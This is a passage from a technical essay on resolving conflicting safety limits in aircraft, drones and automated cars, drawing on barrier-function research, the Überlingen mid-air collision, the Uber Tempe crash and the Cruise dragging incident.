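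The merged value is always below the smallest of the three, by at most (ln 3)/κ. The simulation used κ = 0.007 per metre, so the aircraft could react as though it were up to 157 metres closer to a limit than it was. A larger κ reduces this extra caution but makes the switch from one limit to another more abrupt.

Merging simplifies the calculation, but it doesn't make contradictory limits compatible. Finding the general conditions under which a merged function is valid remains an open problem, according to the paper. The filter also had no formal actuator limits, although the engineers tuned it to keep commands reasonable.

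### Braking between an obstacle and a follower

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has an obstacle 40 metres ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at

20² / (2 × 40) = 5.0 m/s²

or more. A barrier function gives the same answer. If the designer plans for braking at 5 m/s², h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Here both are 40 metres, so h is zero and the condition requires at least 5.0 m/s².

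Another car is following at the same speed. Its driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 53.3 metres

to stop. If the gap between the cars is 15 metres, the first car must take at least 38.3 metres to stop, so it may brake at up to about 5.2 m/s². Any rate from 5.0 to 5.2 satisfies both limits. If the gap is only 10 metres, the first car must take at least 43.3 metres, and the ceiling falls to about 4.6. No rate is both at least 5.0 and at most 4.6, so the set of permitted commands is empty.

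The table compares three braking rates for the 10-metre gap. It assumes that the cars have equal mass and stay together after a rear impact, that each keeps braking at the same rate, and that the obstacle doesn't move. The last row uses the unrounded ceiling of 4.615 m/s².

| Braking rate | First impact | Second impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m/s² | Follower hits the car at a closing speed of 3.2 m/s | Car hits the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s |
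| 4.8 m/s² | Follower hits the car at a closing speed of 2.2 m/s | Car hits the obstacle at about 5.2 m/s |
| 4.6 m/s² | Car hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s | Follower hits the car at about 6.3 m/s |

The first impacts alone favour braking at 5.0 m/s², since a 3 m/s bump from behind is usually less dangerous than hitting an obstacle at 5.5 m/s. The second impacts also favour it. The 4.6 m/s² ceiling is meant to prevent a rear collision, but it was calculated on the assumption that the car travels 43.3 metres before stopping. The obstacle stops it after 40 metres, so the follower can no longer stop in time. Violating one limit can therefore invalidate the assumptions behind another.

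Braking at 5.0 m/s² leaves the car about 3.4 metres from the obstacle when the follower hits it from behind. After that, the braking ceiling has no purpose, so the car should brake as hard as it can. Braking at 8 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 2.7 m/s instead of 4.2 m/s.

### How much one limit may give way to another

When the permitted set is empty, the optimisation has no answer, and the software has to relax at least one limit. *Weighted relaxation* lets the command break each limit but adds a penalty for doing so. For the car braking at rate a, the problem becomes

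minimise (a − a₀)² + w₁s₁² + w₂s₂², subject to a ≥ 5.0 − s₁ and a ≤ 4.6 + s₂.

Here a₀ is the preferred braking rate, s₁ and s₂ are the amounts by which the car breaks the two limits, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If the weights are large and equal, the car brakes at 4.8 m/s² and breaks both limits by about 0.2. The shape of the penalty can matter as much as the weights. If the penalties are proportional to s₁ and s₂ instead of their squares, the car generally obeys the limit with the larger weight in full and breaks only the other.

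Weighted relaxation can also cause a collision even when the limits don't conflict. Suppose there is no follower, the passengers prefer to brake at 3 m/s², and breaking the obstacle limit has 100 times the weight of departing from that preference. The optimal braking rate is then 4.98 m/s², so the car hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s even though it could have stopped. The impact speed is √(80 × s₁), which rises so steeply from zero that even a tiny shortfall in braking matters. Raising the weight to 10,000 reduces the impact speed to 0.13 m/s but doesn't prevent the collision. It is safer to keep the limits strict until the software finds that no command satisfies them all.

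*Strict relaxation*, also called lexicographic relaxation because it works like alphabetical order, first finds the commands that break the highest-ranked limit least, then the ones among those that break the next limit least, and so on. This prevents comfort from outweighing safety. If the obstacle limit ranks first, the car brakes at 5.0 m/s² however uncomfortable that is.

The drawback is that the smallest gain on a high-ranked limit outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose the obstacle is really 44 metres away and the 40-metre figure leaves a 4-metre margin. Braking at 4.6 would stop the car about half a metre from the obstacle, and the follower would stop just behind it with nobody hurt. Strict relaxation would still brake at 5.0, causing the rear impact to preserve the margin.

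A *rulebook*, an idea from research on driverless cars, gives the designer more control over these trade-offs. Each rule has a score for how badly a plan breaks it, and the designer can rank some rules above others without ranking every pair. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on a higher-ranked rule.

The car's designer could split the obstacle limit into two rules, with a rule against rear impacts between them:

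1. Do not hit the obstacle.
2. Do not let the follower hit the car.
3. Stay 4 metres from the obstacle.

With the obstacle 44 metres away, this rulebook selects braking at 4.6 because this violates only the lowest rule. With the obstacle 40 metres away, it places 5.0 above 4.6. If the rules score predicted impact speeds, this result doesn't depend on the rules' priority order, because braking at 5.0 makes both impacts gentler. The choice between 5.0 and 4.8 does depend on that order, because braking at 4.8 reduces the rear impact but increases the impact with the obstacle. If the designer leaves the two impact rules unranked, the rulebook allows either rate and the software needs another way to choose.

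A reasonable design would combine these methods, always putting avoiding collisions ahead of keeping safety margins, and using weights only for harms that the designer is willing to trade against each other. The scores should measure likely harm, for example by impact speed, because a braking shortfall of 0.2 m/s² means little in itself. How to rank harms to different people remains the ethical question discussed earlier.

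*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* warns that relaxing a safety limit to keep the problem solvable forfeits the formal guarantee. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) makes a similar point about conflicts between safety and stability, which engineers often handle with rules of thumb that weaken what they can prove. The relaxed command may still be the best one available, but the designer needs separate evidence for it.

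### Proving that a common command exists

Designers would rather prove in advance that the permitted set never becomes empty. Checking each limit separately can't prove this, as the car example shows. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) warns that the same is true for a common family of barrier functions, even when a machine has unlimited actuators.

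Some combinations of safety limits are compatible because of their structure. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves that upper and lower limits on each of several outputs, such as a drone's height and sideways position, are all compatible if the machine has as many controls as outputs and can steer each output independently. For example, a floor and a ceiling allow a range of commands whose width depends on the distance between them, and the range cannot be empty because the ceiling is above the floor.

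However, the proof assumes that actuators can produce unlimited force, so a drone descending too fast to stop above its floor would pass this test. The theorem doesn't apply to the braking car, since the car has only one control for two distances.

*From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) presents a method that accounts for actuator limits. It finds safe commands at the corners of a region of possible states, then tests whether they prove that every state in the region has a safe command. The test is needed because limits can conflict inside the region even when every corner has a safe command. In one small example from the paper, two limits depend on a state x, and the command must be between 0 and 10. Any command from 0 to 0.625 is safe at x = 0, and any command from 3 to 7 is safe at x = 3. But no command is safe at x = 1.5, because it would have to be at least 1.5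 and at most 1.36.

The proof is easiest when a command has the same effect on each limit throughout the region. The machine can then blend the safe commands from the corners in proportion to its position between them. Mousavi and colleagues also tested a model of three heated rooms that must each stay between 25°C and 30°C. With a single calculation, they found that setting every heater valve to 0.78 satisfies all six limits throughout the region.

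A designer can run these tests before the machine operates, and they need little computing power. Passing a test proves that the limits are compatible, but compatible limits can fail if the test is too cautious. The tests also require a mathematical model of the machine, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. For a drone avoiding an aircraft, the state would have to include the other aircraft's position and velocity, which makes the region much larger.

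### Warning before the set is empty

A machine can also measure how close it is to a conflict. For each possible command, the software calculates the smallest margin to any limit, then finds the command that makes this margin largest. That largest margin is positive if some command satisfies every limit and negative if none does. For the car, it is about +0.1 m/s² with the 15-metre gap and −0.2 m/s² with the 10-metre gap.

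This margin can disappear quickly. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulate a drone that must stay within 500 metres of two radio stations. It is 450 metres from each and flying away at about 20 m/s. An ordinary safety filter starts with a margin of 12 m/s², but half a second later its next command has reduced the margin to −0.19 m/s². The drone could still satisfy either limit alone by accelerating diagonally back towards that station, but the two diagonals point to opposite sides, so neither satisfies both limits.

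Their controller looks one step ahead. It compares nine commands, from the ordinary filter's choice to the one with the largest margin, and selects the smallest change that keeps the next margin above a chosen threshold. In this example, it moves three-eighths of the way towards the largest-margin command and keeps a margin of about 1.5 m/s².

Yang and He then simulated four drones that had to form a radio chain from the shore to a ship while staying at least 10 metres apart. Each link could be at most 850 metres long, and the last drone had to stay within 50 metres of the ship for 30 seconds. With the ship about 1,100 metres out, the new controller and the ordinary filter both completed all 20 runs and gave identical commands. At about 1,220 metres, the new controller completed all 20 runs and the ordinary filter completed none.

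After 32 to 32.5 seconds, the ordinary filter could no longer find a command that satisfied all the safety limits. The new controller had first intervened only one or two seconds earlier. When the ordinary filter failed, the critical radio link was still only 825 to 832 metres long, so the drones had run out of permitted commands before they broke the actual limit.

These results show that early action can prevent a conflict, but the practical advantage is smaller than 20 to 0. Yang and He counted the ordinary filter as failing as soon as it had no solution, whereas a real drone would need to relax a limit or use a fallback at that moment. They also simulated movement in only two dimensions, without wind or other disturbances, and tested one threshold at two ship distances. A one-step forecast might also come too late for a machine that needs several seconds to change course.

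### The VISTA F-16 flights

The US Air Force's X-62 VISTA is an F-16 modified to test new flight-control software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe five flights in September 2024 in which the X-62 used control barrier functions to enforce limits on height, position and acceleration. To their knowledge, these were the first such tests on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

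The system, called Guardrails, doesn't solve the usual optimisation problem. Instead, it repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately. The smallest distance to any limit during that turn gives a safety value, h. The system then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

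The constant β determines how sharply the system intervenes. Far from the limits, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows the backup turn. Suppose the pilot rolls towards the fence at 40 degrees per second and the backup command is to roll away at 10. If λ is 0.8, the two weighted commands cancel and the bank angle stays the same.

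This design avoids an empty set by requiring one manoeuvre, a level turn, to satisfy every limit. The turn takes the aircraft away from the fence at constant height, so it doesn't bring the aircraft closer to the floor or ceiling. The acceleration limit was 4g, and a level turn at a 75-degree bank needs about 3.9g. In a much steeper turn, the aircraft would have to exceed 4g or lose height. The designer can therefore check for conflicts by studying this one manoeuvre instead of every possible command. The disadvantage is that Guardrails treats a situation as unsafe if the turn wouldn't work, even if another escape would.

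In the first test that combined a fence with a height floor, the pilot flew towards the fence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach the fence and the floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft away from the fence, to an angle of about 60 degrees, and commanded 1 to 3g to keep it above the floor. An arbiter that could choose only one function might have turned the aircraft while it continued to descend, or pulled it up while it continued towards the fence.

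In a later test with all three types of limit, the pilot rolled hard towards the fence and lowered the nose. Guardrails resisted the roll as the aircraft reached the floor. It then let the pilot pull up, but limited the command to 4g. In another test of about 10 minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits, but the aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points but had several control problems. The measured acceleration exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the system limited the commanded acceleration and used a simplified model of the aircraft's response. A lower command limit would have left a margin for this. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, as control alternated between the pilot and the backup turn. A stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing, but the engineers chose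 to leave the pilot more control. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests because the system didn't protect airspeed.

The flights are strong evidence that one controller can enforce several compatible limits on a real aircraft against an uncooperative pilot, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it does so. Even if the 14 test points had been a random sample, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. None of the tests involved limits that no single action could satisfy, so they don't show how well any method of relaxing limits works in flight.

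The tests didn't include avoiding another aircraft either. Singletary and colleagues propose adding this with an evasive backup manoeuvre and a minimum distance between the two aircraft. That would be harder than adding another fence, because the other aircraft moves and might be on the inside of the turn. The designer would have to show that the evasive manoeuvre also respects the fence, the floor and the acceleration limit, or provide several backups and a rule for choosing between them.

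## Settling conflicts between systems that share no controller

A controller can enforce limits only on the machine it commands. When conflicting safety functions belong to different machines or companies, a priority order inside one does not bind the other. Suppose two delivery drones from different operators meet head-on, and both operators have ranked aircraft avoidance first. If one drone turns left and the other turns right, both move to the same side and collide, even though each followed its own priority order correctly.

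An arbiter could prevent this, but no component receives both drones' triggers, and neither operator has authority over the other's machine. The same problem arises when one command comes from a person on the ground, as it did over southern Germany in 2002.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at about 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders and data stored in the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS II).

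| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS II alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both aircraft start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS II tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
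| 8 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard |

The Tupolev's instructor, who was in command, called for a descent before the controller had finished speaking. The pilot was already pushing the nose down when the advisory to climb came. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. Nobody had acknowledged the controller's first instruction, so he repeated it, which ended the discussion. He also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

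The Tupolev's operating manual supported both choices. It called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions and described the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The crew had trained on TCAS II in classrooms and in a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, and they began to descend within about two seconds of their advisory. They reported the advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. BFU judged that delay too long in general, but concluded that the pilots could not have reported sooner because the radio channel was busy.

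If either aircraft had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The crews were in danger because they were following different rules, and at least four rules applied that night.

| Source of the rule | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Descend | No instruction |
| TCAS II | Climb | Descend |
| International right-of-way rule | Keep course and speed | Give way |
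| Russia's published rule for converging aircraft | Descend | Climb |

Any of these rules could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS II. Following the Russian rule would also have meant descending for the Tupolev's crew, but their recorded remarks mention the controller's instruction, not the rule.

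BFU found two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advisory. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory regulations, and the air navigation company for tolerating one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization revised its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Appreciating Value*, quotes US guidance that a pilot should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had already told pilots in a 1998 leaflet to follow the advisory when the two conflicted, but other documents still contradicted this in 2002.

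### How two aircraft choose complementary manoeuvres

The two collision-avoidance systems over Überlingen coordinated with each other. TCAS II interrogates nearby transponders by radio and uses their replies to calculate distance, bearing and height. When the system on one aircraft selects a path above another equipped aircraft, it sends a message that restricts the second system to passing below. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the system on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. The Boeing's address was 894012 in hexadecimal and the Tupolev's was 154F38, so the Boeing's system would have reversed in that case.

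According to the FAA, two aircraft receive coordinated advisories only if both carry TCAS II or its successor with resolution advisories switched on. An aircraft whose transponder doesn't report altitude never triggers a resolution advisory, and one without a working transponder usually triggers no alert at all.

Coordination also depends on both crews obeying their advisories. Eight seconds before the Überlingen collision, the two aircraft were less than 100 feet apart in height and descending at almost the same rate, but the systems were still advising the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Version 7.1 of the software, introduced in 2010, added logic to reverse advisories when one aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory. A reversal could have sent the Boeing up and let the Tupolev continue down. This makes coordination less dependent on obedience, though a late reversal leaves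 the crews little time to respond.

### What the controller doesn't know

Deneufchâtel writes that the air traffic controllers' conflict alert still operates independently of the airborne system. A controller who reacts to a ground alert may therefore give a pilot one instruction while an airborne advisory gives another. Controllers should not contradict an advisory once they know about it, but they normally learn of it only when the pilot reports it by radio. Deneufchâtel calls this delay the "blind period". Over Überlingen, it lasted 23 of the 36 seconds between the advisories and the collision.

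Pilots can still break the rule adopted after Überlingen for this period. A pilots' forum post by Squawk7777 (2013), a weak source for the details, reproduces a summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011. One crew followed its advisory at first, then switched to the controller's instructions, and the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to US guidance from the same year, described by Rosenkrans, wrong responses had become rare, but pilots were still sometimes slow to report advisories.

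France's Air and Space Academy recommends a datalink that automatically tells the controller when an aircraft carries out an advisory, according to Deneufchâtel. Over Überlingen, the controller's first instruction began seven seconds before the advisories, so even an instant message would have come too late to stop it. A message might have stopped the second instruction, which began seven seconds after the advisories and ended the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit. But a message sent only once an aircraft had started to obey would have reported the Boeing's descent and not the Tupolev's advisory to climb, which its crew did not follow. The datalink should therefore report the advisory itself as well as the response.

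The academy also wants more aircraft to carry out advisories automatically. This would have made the Tupolev climb unless its crew intervened, but it would also make aircraft respond to false advisories unless the system could screen them out. A datalink carries less risk because it gives the controller information and leaves the flying to the pilots. The academy's third proposal, a worldwide standard for ground alerts, would make their timing more predictable, so engineers could check it against the timing of airborne advisories.

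### NASA's three tests for a right-of-way rule

Machines that don't exchange messages need a rule that still gives them compatible answers. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Air Traffic Priority Rules*, NASA researchers Narkawicz, Muñoz and Maddalon treat such a rule as a function of two aircraft's positions and velocities. The function returns "true" if an aircraft has priority and "false" if it must manoeuvre. They propose three tests for such rules.

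- Safe: the two aircraft never both have priority, because then neither would manoeuvre.
- Effective: exactly one aircraft has priority.
- Stable: small differences between the data that the two aircraft use do not lead to incompatible answers.

One rule gives priority to the higher aircraft. It is safe if both aircraft use identical data, since they can't both be the higher one. It is effective unless they are at exactly the same height, in which case neither has priority.

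The rule fails the third test in practice. Suppose drone A is at 100 metres, drone B is at 101 metres, and both are climbing at 3 metres per second. Each measures its own height perfectly but receives the other's height one second late. Drone A compares its own 100 metres with a reading of 98 metres for drone B, and drone B compares its own 101 metres with a reading of 97 metres for drone A. Each calculates that it is the higher drone, so neither manoeuvres.

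A margin prevents this. If a drone has priority only when it appears to be more than 3 metres higher, B's apparent advantage of 4 metres gives it priority, while A's of 2 metres is too small. If the error in each comparison is at most 3 metres, they can't both have priority. However, both may have to manoeuvre when they are at nearly the same height, so they also need a rule that makes their manoeuvres compatible.

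Narkawicz and colleagues prove that no rule based only on positions and velocities can pass strict versions of all three tests. Suppose aircraft A has priority over aircraft B, and the two then gradually exchange positions and velocities. By the end, B must have priority, so priority has to switch at some point during the exchange. Near that point, a tiny error can make the two aircraft disagree about which has priority. They therefore relax the tests to allow both aircraft to lack priority near the switch.

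A rule can avoid this problem by using information that doesn't vary continuously, as TCAS II does with transponder addresses. A rule that always gave priority to the aircraft with the lower address would pass all three tests, as long as each aircraft had received the other's address correctly. But it would ignore circumstances, and could require an aircraft with a failed engine to manoeuvre around one with no faults.

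Established rules can fail the tests too. Under US rules, when two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same height, the one on the other's right has the right of way. Narkawicz and colleagues wrote this rule and the overtaking rule as a formula and found positions in which each aircraft is on the other's right, so the formula gives both priority. This can happen when they approach from nearly opposite directions on offset paths. If the formula instead gives neither aircraft priority in these positions, it is safe but leaves many situations undecided.

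Human pilots may resolve such a case by looking at each other, but software needs an exact rule. The tests can find these gaps with little effort before two operators adopt a rule. They don't show that the aircraft without priority can manoeuvre in time, and they assume that both aircraft use the same rule, which was not true over Überlingen.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

Companies can also end a conflict by disabling one of the functions, as Uber did with the emergency braking on its automated test cars, which were modified Volvos. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

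According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's driving system was in control. The companies said this was partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so either system was likely to misread the other's signals. The other reason they gave was that the brake module had no way to prioritize one braking command over another if it received them from both systems.

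Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms and to give the human operator time to take over. When the delay ended, the system still didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent the collision. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

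Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² throughout those 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. This is a best case, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber's software limited how quickly braking could increase.

Volvo's own system would probably have done better. In Volvo's simulations, it warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

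The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It found that disabling Volvo's functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn, so the remaining protection depended on one person's attention.

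Switching off one of the conflicting functions also removes its protection. Before doing so, the companies should list every danger the function covers and show that something else covers each one at least as well. Uber's system failed this comparison because it wouldn't brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe, whereas Volvo's would. If nothing can replace the function, the companies can restrict operation, for example by testing at lower speeds, until both systems can run together.

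In this case, both systems could have run together, but this required changes from both companies. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority. Volvo's warning and braking then stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

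### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public convention, such as a right-of-way rule | Machines that meet as strangers | Several conventions may apply, and compliance is voluntary in the moment |
| Coordination message, as in TCAS II | Machines with compatible equipment | It leaves out machines without the equipment and people who don't receive the message |
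| Contract naming the controlling system | Known suppliers whose systems share one machine | It doesn't bind outsiders, and a software update can undermine it |
| Disabling one function | Systems that interfere and cannot yet run together | It removes protection that the other system may not replace |

A contract is usually the best choice when the companies know each other, because they can change the hardware and test their systems together. The contract should name the component that enforces the agreed priority, since Uber and Volvo's brake module couldn't have applied a priority before the companies changed the design. It should also require both companies to repeat the tests whenever either changes its software.

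Systems that share no controller can't have a prior agreement for every encounter, so they need a convention, a coordination message, or both. A message is better when it gets through, because the machines can then choose manoeuvres that suit the situation. They still need a convention for when the radio fails or the other machine isn't equipped to exchange messages.

The convention and the message should agree wherever possible. If one drone receives a message and the other's reply is lost, the first will follow the message while the second falls back on the convention. If the message and the convention conflict, as TCAS II and the Russian rule did over Überlingen, the drones may make the same manoeuvre and stay on a collision course.

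## Choosing a fallback state when stopping is dangerous

A machine that can't continue its task needs a fallback state, and the simplest one is to stop. Stopping suits most factory machines, but not a burning train in a tunnel or a ship drifting towards rocks. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), a study of backup systems for automated cars, likewise points out that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state.

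The best fallback state depends on what triggered the fallback as well as where the system is. A car that loses one of several overlapping sensors on a motorway can usually drive on slowly to somewhere safer. If its steering is unreliable, driving on may be more dangerous than stopping in traffic.

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that takes a car to its minimal risk condition. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

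### Four ways for a car to stop

A car has four main options, and each needs more working equipment than the one before.

- Stop in place: the car brakes in a straight line, which needs only the brakes.
- Stop in lane: the car brakes while following its lane, which also needs steering and a view of the lane.
- Pull over: the car parks on the hard shoulder or at the kerb, which also needs a view of the traffic beside and behind it.
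- Continue slowly to a refuge, such as a lay-by or a motorway exit: nearly everything has to keep working for several minutes.

The difference between the first two matters on bends. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s needs about 112 metres to stop. If it went straight ahead for that distance on a bend with a radius of 1 km, it would end up about 6 metres to the side of its lane (112² / 2,000), which is more than a lane's width.

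The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an early industry list, groups the options more coarsely into "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path". It lists parking outside the traffic lanes as the preferred option whenever the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect what is around it. The table summarises its examples of when a car may have to stop in its path instead.

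| Fault or condition | Why the car can't park |
|---|---|
| Main power fails in stop-and-go traffic | The backup power may run out before the car reaches the roadside |
| An axle breaks | The car can't keep control of its path and speed |
| A steering or braking actuator doesn't carry out its command | The car can't rely on completing the manoeuvre |
| Several redundant sensors contradict each other | The software doesn't know which data to believe |
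| An insect swarm or similar event blinds several sensors | The driving system can no longer function |
| A cyberattack has no known countermeasure | The driving system can no longer function |
| The backup power fails too | The driving system can no longer function |
| The road floods, or an obstacle blocks both road and shoulder | There is nowhere to go |

Some failures don't appear in the table because redundant equipment lets the car finish its trip, possibly at a lower speed or only on certain roads. For the rest, the consortium wants every car to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback. For example, a car travelling at 120 km/h should reserve enough power to brake from that speed, and should then stay still without power.

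The consortium did not specify when a car should give up trying to park. A designer can set a time limit based on the resource that is running out. Suppose the backup power lasts 60 seconds and the car is travelling at 25 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² takes a little over 8 seconds, so the car can look for a gap in the traffic for about 50 seconds before it has to brake to a stop in its lane.

### Adding the two risks

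A fallback has one risk while the car is moving and another while it waits for help. The table adds these two risks for a fault on a motorway that leaves the steering and most sensors working. Its values are illustrative probabilities of a serious collision if help takes 30 minutes to arrive.

| Fallback | Risk while moving | Risk while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
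| Pull over | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Continue to a refuge | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.33% |

Continuing to a refuge is the best choice here. If the trigger is instead unreliable steering, the risk while moving rises to 0.5% for stopping in the lane, 5% for pulling over and 10% for continuing to the refuge. The total risks become 3.5%, 5.3% and about 10%, so the car should stop in its lane. The best choice also depends on how soon help arrives. If the steering worked and a recovery crew arrived in 5 minutes, pulling over would have a total risk of 0.25%, slightly less than the 0.3% for continuing to the refuge.

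British guidance follows similar reasoning. The British Standards Institution first issued its guide BSI Flex 1888 in October 2024. Version 2.0, *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), combines the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final condition into a single "minimal risk event". Flaherty explains in *Removing risk from AV manoeuvres* that the guide sorts manoeuvres and conditions by risk and uses the trigger to select the combination with the lowest overall risk. The guide doesn't cover manoeuvres that end without a stop.

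The sum is only as accurate as its estimates, and designers will have little data on rare faults. It is also valid only if the car has identified the trigger correctly, which a driverless car in San Francisco failed to do.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a woman and then dragged her along the road while moving to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. It filed the law firm's report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Koopman used both firms' findings to reconstruct what the car did.

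The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at 21.7 mph and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 mph. She had re-entered its lane 0.78 seconds before that impact. The car could have avoided hitting her by braking at that moment, but it sent its braking command about half a second later.

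The car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, with her still underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop and staying there. Exponent identified three errors behind this response, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car didn't detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its position on the road. Just before impact, she was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its laser sensors.

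Other evidence pointed to a person under the car. Its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her, and the software had last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the second impact. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout. About 2 seconds into the pullover, a front wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement. The software treated this as a loss of traction and slowed the car to a stop, but did not recognise that anyone was underneath. If the car had not stopped then, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

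Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a fallback that reacted only to such failures would have missed this danger. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study of supervised road tests in which faults caused only 14% of the automation's disengagements. Another 69% came from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a system can perceive or do even when every part works. Designers should probably expect many fallbacks to begin when the system has misread its surroundings, although these figures cover disengagements, not crashes.

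### A manoeuvre that started without a check

Cruise's car went from an emergency stop to a pullover without establishing that it was safe to move. The stop should have stayed latched until the car met a stricter condition than reaching zero speed. The consortium's 2019 list has a similar gap. Its crash example involves damage that prevents the car from leaving the traffic lane. Cruise's car could still drive, so the list's general preference for parking out of the way would have applied. The list includes only sample conditions, but they focus on whether a car can move and barely cover whether someone might be touching it.

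In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It said in the recall notice that the collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. Cruise said the new software would have kept the car stationary after the October crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

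The recall corrected the response to this kind of crash, but any rule that depends on the type of collision can still fail if the software gets the type wrong. A more robust rule would keep the car still after any impact that could involve a person, until it has evidence that moving is safe. A designer could require all of the following:

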